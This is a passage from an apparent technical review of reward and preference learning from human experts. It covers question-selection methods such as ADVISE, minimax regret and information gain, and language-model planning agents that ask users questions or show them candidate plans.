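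Errors in the estimated advantages can make their total around a loop positive. An agent that treats the advantages as rewards can then circle forever, much like the Kangaroo agent that kept climbing the same ladder. An agent that instead chooses the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state does not accumulate them as rewards.

### What people believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones and that they expect the agent to act optimally afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions the second assumption. A route along a cliff edge may be best for a perfect driver but terrible for a learner. The paper replaces $Q^*$ and $V^*$ with the values of the policy that the person thinks the agent will follow.

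To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a simulated car driving well and others the car crashing, then asked everyone to compare pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. After attention checks, the analysis covered 138 of 259 participants and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

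They also simulated an agent that sometimes moved at random in a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random 50% of the time, answers from a simulated adviser who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when the adviser assumed perfect control. Knowing the true error rate gave the best result at three of the four rates tested, but assuming perfect control worked better at the 10% rate.

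Other papers make different assumptions about what people compare. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the person's estimate of future reward to the partial return, so a program can recover the person's goals even if their beliefs about the environment are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between return and regret, in which people need to understand only what happens under the policy they are judging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to unfinished chains of reasoning, on the grounds that people judge them by where they seem to be heading. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats return and regret as the two mainstream models.

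Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to make people's answers fit the model. Showing participants the partial return or regret of each segment brought their answers closer to the chosen model, as did training them to use that model. Showing these figures is impractical because it requires already knowing the reward. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, their answers did not conform to one of the target models, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some cases. A question that asks an expert to compare two plans should therefore specify whether to judge the results or the decisions.

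### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues extend the softmax rule to almost anything a person does that reveals what they want, and call this approach reward-rational choice. The designer has to specify the options the person chose from and the robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectories themselves |
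| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectories themselves |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping in place or carrying on |
| "Avoid the rug" | All the instructions the person might have given | The trajectories that fit each instruction |

Preference statements fit this scheme too, with the listed actions as options. The assumed set of options can be wrong, though. For example, a demonstrator who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut will seem to dislike the shortcut.

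The program combines different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each source, which offers another way to weigh an expert against a demonstrator. Suppose $\beta$ is 3 for the expert's advice and 1 for each demonstrated choice, and all of them concern the same pair of actions. One piece of advice then counts as much as three demonstrated choices, so it would take four contrary choices to outweigh it. In the linear program of Kunapuli and colleagues, by contrast, demonstrations could reduce advice with a zero margin to a tie but never reverse it.

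$\beta$ also has a clearer meaning than the linear program's weights because it describes how reliably someone picks the better option. Liu and colleagues review methods that estimate it for each person, and some that let it vary by topic. But multiplying probabilities assumes that mistakes are independent, so if an expert repeats one misconception in four statements, the program counts one piece of evidence four times.

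### People with different values

Disagreement between people can also look like noise. Suppose six in ten drivers always choose the fast road and the other four always choose the quiet one. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices will rate the fast road slightly higher and treat every driver as nearly indifferent, although each has a firm preference. Liu and colleagues say that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, one for each group or one for each person.

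Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate reward for each value, such as speed or comfort, and describe each person by the weights they give to these rewards. Their method learns both what each value means in a particular task and how much each person cares about it. They test it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. The weights are hard to learn in the route-choice problem because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is always also the cheapest, we cannot tell from a driver's choices which of the two they care about.

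*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) estimates how many comparisons such learning needs. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and halving the allowed error requires four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that each trajectory's score on every objective is known, so the result covers learning the weights but not discovering the objectives.

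Separate weights make sense for drivers who disagree about speed and comfort, because each can be right about their own preferences. They make less sense for two builders who disagree about how deep a foundation must be to keep a house standing. At least one builder is wrong, and a program that gives each a separate reward function will preserve the mistake.

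## Choosing which question to ask the expert

Most of the learners described so far let the expert decide what to advise on. Odom and Natarajan argue that people who know a task but not machine learning tend to offer broad trends, which the demonstrations already make clear. A driving instructor advising a program will probably begin with stopping at red lights, although the recorded drives contain hundreds of examples. The instructor may not know that the recordings include no level crossings, or that the demonstrator keeps rolling through stop signs. Which advice is useful depends on what the learner has already learned, and the learner can check that more easily than the expert can.

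Machine learning researchers had faced a similar problem with labels. If a person has time to label only a few documents, the program should choose informative ones. A common method, uncertainty sampling, selects the example whose label the program predicts with the least confidence. PGPlanner applies the same idea when it requests advice about choices with high entropy, and ADVISE, Odom and Natarajan's system, applies it to inverse reinforcement learning.

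### How ADVISE selects a question

ADVISE starts with a set of demonstrations and a budget of questions:

1. It learns a reward and a policy from the demonstrations alone.
2. It groups states in which the demonstrator behaved similarly, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. It scores the uncertainty of each state and averages the scores within each cluster.
4. It asks the expert about the cluster with the highest average. The expert gives one preferred set and one avoided set for the whole cluster.
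5. It adds the answer to the linear program of Kunapuli and colleagues, learns a new reward and policy, and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The uncertainty of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$U(s)=w\,F(s)+(1-w)\,G(s)$$

$F(s)$ is the entropy of the demonstrator's actions in that state, $G(s)$ is the entropy of the learned policy there, and the designer chooses the weight $w$. Suppose the demonstrator passed through a state ten times. If they took one action nine times and another once, then

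$$F=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

If they took each action five times, $F$ is about 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

This formula needs an adjustment for states with few visits. A state that the demonstrator visited once has an entropy of zero, as if the right action were certain, and the entropy of a state with no visits is undefined. Odom and Natarajan suggest Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary observation of each action. With four actions, the entropy is then 1.33 after one visit and 1.39, the maximum, after none. This makes the learner more likely to ask about states that nobody demonstrated, where the expert's advice is the only evidence.

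The second term, $G$, measures the learner's doubt about which action to take. It is included because a learner can be very unsure of the reward and still know what to do. $G$ changes whenever an answer changes the policy, while $F$ stays the same no matter how many questions the expert answers. The published algorithm does not remove a cluster after asking about it, so it could ask about the same cluster again if $F$ is high enough.

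### Mistakes that look certain

A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time has zero entropy, just like one who is always right, so only the policy term can flag the mistake. In Odom and Natarajan's small grid, the demonstrator goes the wrong way in three neighbouring cells of the bottom row. These moves conflict with those in the surrounding cells, which suggest that the goal is to the right. If the learner compromises by giving two actions equal Q-values and ruling out the rest, $G$ is 0.69, and with $w=0.5$ the state scores 0.35.

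If going right and going down are equally good in another cell, and the demonstrator does each half the time, $F$ and $G$ are both 0.69, so the cell scores 0.69. ADVISE would ask about this harmless tie before the mistake. It might miss the mistake entirely, because it learns the policy from the same demonstrations. If the learned reward fits the wrong moves well, the policy will favor them as strongly as the demonstrator did.

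The policy term also depends on the scale of the rewards, because ADVISE gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. In the ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, going north-east from the start has a Q-value of 0.43 and the other two moves have 0.39. Although north-east is the best move, the three probabilities are nearly equal, so the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three actions. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the task unchanged but lowers the entropy to 0.14. The designer's limit on the size of rewards therefore affects how much the policy term counts.

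Clustering can also hide consistent mistakes. Odom and Natarajan hope that the demonstrator's errors will end up in a cluster together, which is plausible in their grid because the wrong move is not correct in any other cell. But a driver who rolls through stop signs also keeps moving at green lights. The two situations have the same action frequencies, so k-means would put them in one cluster, and the expert would have to give one answer for both. State information, such as whether there is a stop sign, would separate them. Odom and Natarajan say it would be easy to add, but they leave it out because some domains lack it.

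### Results with a simulated expert

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE in Wumpus World, Sailing and Traffic Signals. The demonstrator chose poor actions in particular states, and about 10% of its actions were random so that it covered the whole task. The simulated expert was always correct. When asked about a cluster, it recommended the action that was best in the most states in that cluster.

In all three domains, ADVISE did better than a learner with no advice, one that asked about the single most uncertain state, and one that asked about single states chosen at random. Asking more questions improved the results of ADVISE and the uncertainty-based single-state learner, but not those of the random one. Comparing the two single-state learners is the fairest test of the uncertainty score, since both received the same kind of answer. ADVISE's lead over both comes partly from each answer covering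 a whole cluster. A learner that asked about random clusters would have shown how much the score adds when answers cover clusters.

Odom and Natarajan also flew a real drone around a room, where it had to visit three waypoints in order before its battery ran out. The controls were imprecise, and 40% of the demonstrations were noisy. Demonstrations alone did not produce a reasonable policy, but advice about clusters made the drone more reliable. They call this a proof of concept and did not try the single-state methods on the drone.

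The advice had half the weight of the demonstrations, 500 against 1,000. In the two-state world, advice that contradicts a consistent demonstrator would need a weight above 2,001 to do more than tie. Advice probably worked at a lower weight here because the demonstrator behaved well in most states, and those demonstrations supported the expert's corrections.

To see whether the clusters made sense, Odom and Natarajan counted the states whose best action matched the most common one in their cluster:

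| Domain | States that match their cluster | Lowest possible figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World | 94.2% | 25% |
| Sailing | 91.3% | 33.3% |
| Traffic Signals | 69.6% | 6.3% |

In Traffic Signals, about three states in ten were in a cluster whose advice suited other states better, even though the expert made no mistakes. ADVISE still clearly beat the alternatives there. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because smaller clusters score higher and giving every state its own cluster would score 100%. Clustering quality still matters, since in the test described earlier the agent did worse as Odom and Natarajan misplaced more states.

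The paper says that the results show an advantage over collecting all the advice in advance, but none of the alternatives it tested let an expert choose what advice to give. The experiments therefore do not test the plausible claim that experts volunteer redundant advice. PGPlanner's comparison with upfront preferences comes closer to testing it, although a single researcher supplied both kinds of advice.

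### Asking only what could change the policy

ADVISE stops when its budget runs out and has no way to tell whether it has asked enough. Regan and Boutilier offer a stopping rule based on minimax regret. The program keeps a set $\mathcal{R}$ of all the rewards that fit the answers so far. For each policy, it finds the reward in this set under which the policy falls furthest short of the best one, then picks the policy with the smallest such shortfall:

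$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',r)-V(\pi,r)\Big]$$

If the result is zero, the policy is optimal for every reward that remains possible, and further questions cannot improve it.

The robot can cross a rug or go around it, which takes two extra moves with a penalty of 1 each. Suppose the owner's penalty for crossing the rug is somewhere between 0 and 5.

| Route | Shortfall if the penalty is 0 | Shortfall if the penalty is 5 | Worst case |
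|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Go round | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the robot has to choose a route now, it should go round, which has a maximum regret of 2. It can instead ask whether the penalty is at least 2.5. If the owner says yes, going round is best whatever the exact penalty, and the robot can stop asking. If the owner says no, crossing becomes the better choice, with a maximum regret of 0.5. Asking whether the penalty is at least 2 would have shown which route was best with either answer.

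Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing these questions. The first is to ask whether the reward with the widest range of possible values lies above the midpoint of that range. If the penalty for breaking a vase in another room could be anything from 0 to 100, the first question would be about the vase, although neither route goes near it. The second method gives more weight to rewards that affect the current policy or the rival policy that makes it look worst, so the first question would be about the rug.

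With this method, the expert has to answer questions about numbers, which preference statements were meant to avoid. Each answer also permanently rules out part of the set of possible rewards, so one wrong answer can exclude the true reward. The calculation is hard for large problems, and Regan and Boutilier describe it as theoretically intractable in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. Considering only policies that could be best for some possible reward can speed it up, but there are usually so many of these that the paper proposes adding and removing them as the questions proceed.

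A program can ask the same kind of question by watching what a person does instead of requesting numbers. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that chooses the tasks in which it watches a person. In each task, the person can stay in a state, with its unknown reward plus a known bonus, or leave for a reference state worth 0. If the person stays when the bonus is 0, the unknown reward is at least 0. If they leave when the bonus is −0.5, it is at most 0.5. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks reduce a range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002, for every state at once. The agent could not achieve this by watching a single task, however long it watched. The result assumes that the agent can set up any task and that the person always acts optimally.

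### Questions that people can answer

Experts make mistakes, and some questions make mistakes more likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one its owner prefers. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart, so the answer would be close to random.

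Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. This equals the difference between two entropies:

$$\text{gain}(Q)=H(\text{answer}\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid Q,r)\big]$$

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be of their answer, averaged over the rewards they might have. The best questions are easy for the person to answer but have answers the robot cannot predict.

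Suppose the robot assigns probability 1/2 to reward A, under which its owner doesn't mind the rug, and 1/2 to reward B, under which crossing a rug gives a reward of −5. The owner's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=0.5$. The robot can show the owner one of three pairs of routes, and the table gives the entropies in bits.

| Pair of routes | Chance of preferring the second under A | Chance under B | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Gain |
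|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cross one rug, or go round in two more moves | 27% | 82% | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Cross two rugs, or go round in five more moves | 8% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The third pair is best because the owner would have a clear opinion under either reward. Volume removal, a popular earlier method, scores the first and third pairs equally because its score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is always an optimal question under this score. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because programs fail to find the optimum and return more useful questions instead.

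The policy entropy in ADVISE has a similar fault. It is the same whether two actions are equally good or the learner doesn't know which is better, but the expert's answer would help only in the second case.

Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a penalty in bits, based for example on how long it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, the robot would ask about the third pair but not the second. If the penalty is based on time, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. In simulations, the robot learned the reward faster with information gain than with volume removal, and people who worked with a real robot arm reported that the information-gain questions were easier.

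Unlike minimax regret, this measure counts information about any part of the reward, including parts that affect no decision, so a clear question about the vase could score higher than one about the rug. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) addresses this with a narrower measure. It estimates the effect of a treatment from clinicians' comparisons of pairs of patient outcomes. Each question is the one expected to reveal most about that effect in the target group of patients, even if it reveals little about the clinicians' other preferences.

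### Questions about what the demonstrator neglected

Information gain depends on the robot's beliefs, so it is a poor guide to which question to ask if the robot is confident for bad reasons, such as a consistent mistake by the expert. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to people. The robot may then conclude that its owner doesn't mind hot coffee near people, and expect to learn little by asking.

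*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's beliefs before the robot asks a question. An existing method uses the variance in the demonstrations to estimate which features the person taught well and which they neglected, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have almost no effect. Its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so the usual information-gain rule selects questions about them.

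In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects, this raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information-gain questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with a stove, where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Another version kept the original beliefs but chose questions to learn about the neglected features. It learned more slowly, so discarding the misleading evidence mattered as well as asking about the right features.

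The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned from ten questions, and the two worked especially well together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the participants what the robot should aim for and told the robot which features it had been taught badly. In the simulations, where the robot had to identify those features itself, it sometimes discarded good evidence and started off worse. The method might also treat someone who consistently carries the cup too close to people as a careful teacher, because it uses variance to detect bad teaching.

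In the simulations too, explanations had a drawback when the demonstrator had neglected only one feature. They improved the results for the first few questions and then made them worse. A person who considers only the distance from people gives no information about how to weigh it against the distance from the laptop. One participant in the study was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

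### Neural reward models and costly questions

To calculate information gain, a program needs a sample of the rewards that fit the answers so far. Drawing this sample is manageable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but much harder when it is a neural network with thousands of parameters. The usual substitute is to train several networks and ask the expert about the pair of trajectories on which they disagree most.

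*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes PreferenceEKF, a method that needs less computation. It restricts the network's parameters to combinations of 200 directions and tracks a normal distribution over the 200 coefficients. After each answer, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. This update uses only the latest answer, while the other methods retrain on every answer they have received. PreferenceEKF can then sample as many networks from the distribution as it needs.

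On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than training five separate networks and predicted preferences as well or better. Zhou and Biyik also compared information gain with two other ways of choosing questions, disagreement and entropy. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods of estimating uncertainty.

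Better questions did not clearly improve the agents' behaviour, though. Agents trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method was used, and about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the true reward. A program supplied most of the answers. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of people instead, none of the methods predicted them well, which they attribute to the people having different preferences.

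Choosing questions by information gain can also work less well than choosing them at random. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulates people choosing settings for an assistive device such as an exoskeleton. The program has to learn both what the user wants and how each setting affects that user. Because it does not know these effects in advance, each question requires the user to try a new setting for about two minutes.

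Park and Collins estimated how many questions it would take to predict 90% of preferences correctly. Choosing questions at random took 958, compared with 563 for information gain. But the advantage of information gain shrank as the number of outcomes that users cared about grew, and at the highest number tested it did worse than random. Park and Collins suggest that information gain favored unusual combinations of outcomes, where the candidate rewards differ only because little data constrains them. Their own method looks one step ahead and picks the setting expected to reduce uncertainty across the whole region where the user's preference is unclear. It took 413 questions and kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew.

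At two minutes each, 413 questions would still take nearly 14 hours. Much of that effort went into distinguishing options that were almost equally good. When the test included only pairs with at least a moderate difference, about 50 questions were enough. Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on people.

### When to ask about near-ties

Whether to ask the expert about near-ties depends on how the answers will be used. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study a program that must determine which response people prefer in each pair from a fixed list of pairs of language-model responses. Many existing methods ask about the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun argue that the program should ask about a pair only while it is unclear which response is better.

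Suppose the program estimates that the first answer in one pair is better by 3, give or take 2, and that the first answer in another pair is better by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is at least 1, so the first answer must be better. In the second pair, the difference could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could be better. A simple version of the method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the highest result. The first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.3, so the program asks about the second.

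To show how many questions this can avoid, they consider $d$ unrelated pairs, where the difference is 1 in all but one pair and a small number $\epsilon$ in the other. Asking about the least precise estimate spreads the questions almost evenly, so the program keeps returning to pairs it has already settled. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs $d/\epsilon^2$ answers, while the new rule needs $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 10,000 compared with 200. For a more elaborate version of the method, Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of answers is within a constant factor of the minimum any method would need, provided that the differences in reward are not too large.

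This rule selects questions about the near-ties that Bıyık and colleagues try to avoid. Zhao and Jun count a wrong prediction about a near-tie as a full error, so the program has to find out which option the expert prefers. A robot choosing a route loses almost nothing by getting a near-tie wrong, so under minimax regret it could stop asking.

Resolving a near-tie also takes many independent answers. If the difference in reward is 0.1, then under the Bradley–Terry model people choose the better option only 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 answers to distinguish this from an even split with 95% confidence. A company with many labellers might collect that many, but a single expert who saw the same pair again would probably remember the first answer and repeat it.

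## Asking users or showing them options in language-model planning

The methods in the last section assume that the user can answer the questions they choose. Someone planning a trip with a language model may not know the answers yet. Most agents ask anyway, although a user who cannot describe a good plan may still recognise one when shown it.

### From a request to conditions

A planning agent built on a language model usually turns a request into a specification, a list of conditions that a plan must meet. A planner then searches for a plan that meets them all. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some conditions, such as a trip's destination, dates and group size, are fixed, while the others are mostly preferences that the user would trade for something better. The planner treats them all as equally strict.

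In their example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. This excludes a trip whose restaurants average 3.5, even if meals there cost less than half as much and the traveller would gladly take it. Lowering the limit to 3.3 would allow that trip, but also trips with expensive restaurants that are no better. The traveller's real limit is closer to 3.8 in general, but 3.3 when the average meal costs less than \$30. The rating could instead be a soft constraint in PDDL3, but then someone has to choose its weight.

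People rarely state such trade-offs. They tend to express requirements as separate limits, but when they judge a complete option, they let its strengths make up for its weaknesses. How low a rating the traveller would accept also depends on which restaurants are available, and the traveller has not seen them yet.

### How ReSHAPE scores a revised request

ReSHAPE tests the step between the request and the planner, in which an agent receives a specification, may consult the user, and returns a revised specification. Zhang and colleagues built its 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks from existing planning benchmarks.

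A program simulates the user. It scores complete plans from −1 to 1 using six hidden preferences of varying importance, and accepts a plan that scores at most 0.05 below the best plan allowed by the original request. It also has one deal-breaker that no advantage can offset. The agent can ask questions or show plans, and can get at most ten answers or judgments in total. A language model puts each response into words without revealing any numbers.

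Because the program can judge every possible plan, the researchers can measure how well a revised specification matches what the user would accept. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the specification allows, and precision is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. Each plan is weighted by its distance from the acceptance threshold, so one that beats the threshold by 0.2 counts four times as much as one that beats it by 0.05. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is high only when both are high. Finally, a separate planner searches within the revised specification, and the user accepts or rejects the plan it finds.

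In the travel tasks, the planner found an acceptable plan 12% of the time with the original specification and 55% of the time after the researchers added one correct trade-off. This 4.6-fold increase was the largest they found. With a different planner, the rate rose from 14% to 47%. In shopping, it rose from 26% to 38% with one planner and from 22% to 57% with the other. The rate was lowest, at 8% to 11%, when the researchers dropped all the user's preferences, because the planner had almost nothing to guide it.

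These figures show how much an unstated trade-off can matter, but not how often real requests contain one. The researchers gave each simulated user a request that restricts something the user cares little about and omits something they care about more. They then kept only the tasks where the trade-off led to a clearly better plan.

### Showing plans compared with asking questions

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 agent systems, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI with several models, on the travel tasks. The best system recovered 32% of the acceptable plans, while the reference specification, with its single trade-off, allowed 54%. In shopping, no system recovered more than 13%, compared with 53% for the reference. The agents used three quarters of their actions to ask questions or check plans by themselves, and only a tenth to show plans to the user. Systems that showed more plans from outside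 the current specification recovered more of the acceptable plans.

Better models might both show more plans and write better specifications, so the researchers also gave one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four different sets of instructions for the travel tasks:

| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
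| Show one excluded plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Reference specification | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing single plans raised F1 by 9.7 points over asking. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 11.2 points.

One task shows where the difference came from. Two people want to go from Newark to Savannah for three days on a budget of \$1,400. They ask for restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average, which matters little to them, and don't mention the price of meals, which matters a lot. Only three of the 23 restaurants list so few cuisines. As a result, the specification allows 20 plans, although they would accept 51,915.

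The agent that could only ask questions learned that the user generally likes places with fewer cuisines, which was true but supported the condition causing the problem. After ten questions, the agent had changed nothing. The agent that showed plans tried one with three cuisines per restaurant, and the user accepted it. By the end, its specification allowed 47,420 plans, 41% of them acceptable. It had loosened the limits on cuisines and cost without ever working out that the user was trading variety for cheap meals.

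The comparison put asking at a disadvantage because the agent could ask only which direction the user preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. The instructions prohibited questions about trade-offs, such as whether the user would accept more cuisines if meals were cheaper, even though a good human adviser would ask them. The experiment shows that reactions to whole plans are more informative than answers about one attribute at a time, but better questions might narrow the gap.

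The simulated user's preferences are fixed from the start, so the experiment also cannot test whether people discover their preferences by looking at options. Showing plans worked here because the simulated user judged each plan on every attribute, including ones the agent had not asked about.

Recovering more acceptable plans did not always lead to a better result. When Gemini 3.6 Flash was free to choose its own approach, the user accepted 31% to 36% of its final plans, about the same as when it had to show single plans. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 recovered only 20% of the acceptable plans, but the user accepted 47% of its final plans. A planner delivers one plan, so it needs only enough good candidates to find one. In the tests with fixed instructions, acceptance stopped improving after about four judgments. After that, an agent would do better to use its budget to find out what the user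 would reject.

Showing pairs of plans should help with this, since a pair can reveal whether the user accepts a sacrifice only in return for a particular benefit, but the agent has to guess the right trade-off. Gemini 3.6 Flash ended with a meaningful trade-off in 28 of the 88 tasks. In those, its specifications were more precise than the ones it wrote after showing single plans. In the other 60, they were less precise and recovered fewer acceptable plans.

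### Checking the simulated user against people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 students to see whether people would make the same judgments as the simulated user. Each student read about six travellers and chose between two plans for each. Only one plan met the traveller's original conditions. In half of the cases, the other plan offered a trade-off that the simulated user would accept. In the rest, it made the same kind of sacrifice for something the traveller's profile described as unimportant.

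The students chose the plan outside the conditions 42 times out of 60 when the trade-off was good, and 11 times out of 60 when it was not. They agreed with the simulated user 76% of the time. No fixed set of answers could have matched their choices better, because the students often disagreed with one another.

This supports the way the program weighs one attribute against another. But the students worked from a profile that spelled out what mattered to the traveller. Real travellers have no such profile, and the study does not show whether they leave these trade-offs out of their requests or would accept the plans for their own trips. The students also did not talk to an agent, so the study did not test how real people would respond to being asked ten questions or shown ten itineraries. Even with identical information, three in ten choices went against the good trade-off, so an agent should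 allow for differences between people with the same stated priorities.

### Training an agent to ask

An agent can learn some preferences by asking a simple question. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that make breakfast in a simulated home. The agent gets a brief instruction, such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast", and can ask open questions as it works. There are eight tasks and 16 simulated people, with an average of 14 preferences each, such as using non-dairy milk or pouring the cereal before the milk. Between five and six of these preferences apply to a typical task. A language model answers the agent's questions, and small programs check which preferences the agent satisfied.

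Language models tend to assume what the user wants instead of asking. To change this, Patel and colleagues developed a training method called Reflection-DPO. It uses a "teacher" model that can see the person's preferences and a "student" model that cannot:

1. The student attempts a task. At each step, the teacher states what it would have done instead.
2. If the two differ, the student proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the student might ask about toppings.
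3. The program checks whether adding the question makes the student more likely to predict the teacher's action. If it does so by enough, the question becomes the preferred response. Otherwise, the teacher's action does, unless the student finds it too improbable, in which case the program usually discards the example.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the student to favour the preferred response over what it originally did.

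Each training example is therefore a small preference statement, with one preferred and one avoided action in a given situation. The results below are for simulated people whom the student had not met in training:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons before each action (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
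| Teacher, which sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The questions were essential to the training. When Patel and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's actions alone, it asked roughly one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the agent that never asked. It had learned to imitate the teacher's choices without the information they were based on.

Asking users can solve only part of the problem, since the teacher had access to every preference and still failed to satisfy a third of them, often because it left out a step, such as buttering the toast. Reflection-DPO also asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences, because its training didn't penalise unnecessary ones.

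*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that asks fewer questions. A language model lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answer that each would produce, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user, much like the program that Chajewska and colleagues designed for patients. On ADAPT, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for the trained agent. It needed no training and asked roughly two questions per task, about a fifth as many as the trained agent. ReAct asked about as many in the original tests, so choosing questions well and using the answers seem to matter more than asking a lot.

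Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a question-answering task in which users could correct the agent after it acted, and their method often found no benefit in asking first. An answer that the user can easily correct serves the same purpose as a sample itinerary, but an omelet already made with the wrong ingredients would not.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

An agent that has watched someone before may not need to ask them questions or show them options. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The agent sees three recordings of a simulated person's behaviour, then receives a vague instruction in a new room. The paper compares agents that plan directly from the recordings, agents that first put the preference into words, and agents that are given the correct preference. The table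 gives the number of edits needed to turn GPT-5.5's plan into the correct one.

| Source of the preference | Preferences about how to handle or store things | Preferences about the order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Recordings, with the preference stated first | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Correct preference supplied | 0.1 | 9.8 |

The correct plans averaged 16 steps for preferences about handling and storage and 36 for preferences about the order of tasks. Nearly all the errors on handling and storage came from failing to identify the preference, but planning for task-order preferences remained difficult even when the agent knew what the person wanted.

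GPT-5.5 identified 92% of the first kind of preference with the recordings and 82% without them, so common sense accounts for much of its success. For preferences about the order of tasks, it identified 78% with the recordings and 19% without them, which is better evidence that it learned something about the individual. GPT-5.5 also received exact written logs of each action. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified only 58% of all preferences from video, and it did worse at recognising preferences about order when the new room differed from the one in the recordings.

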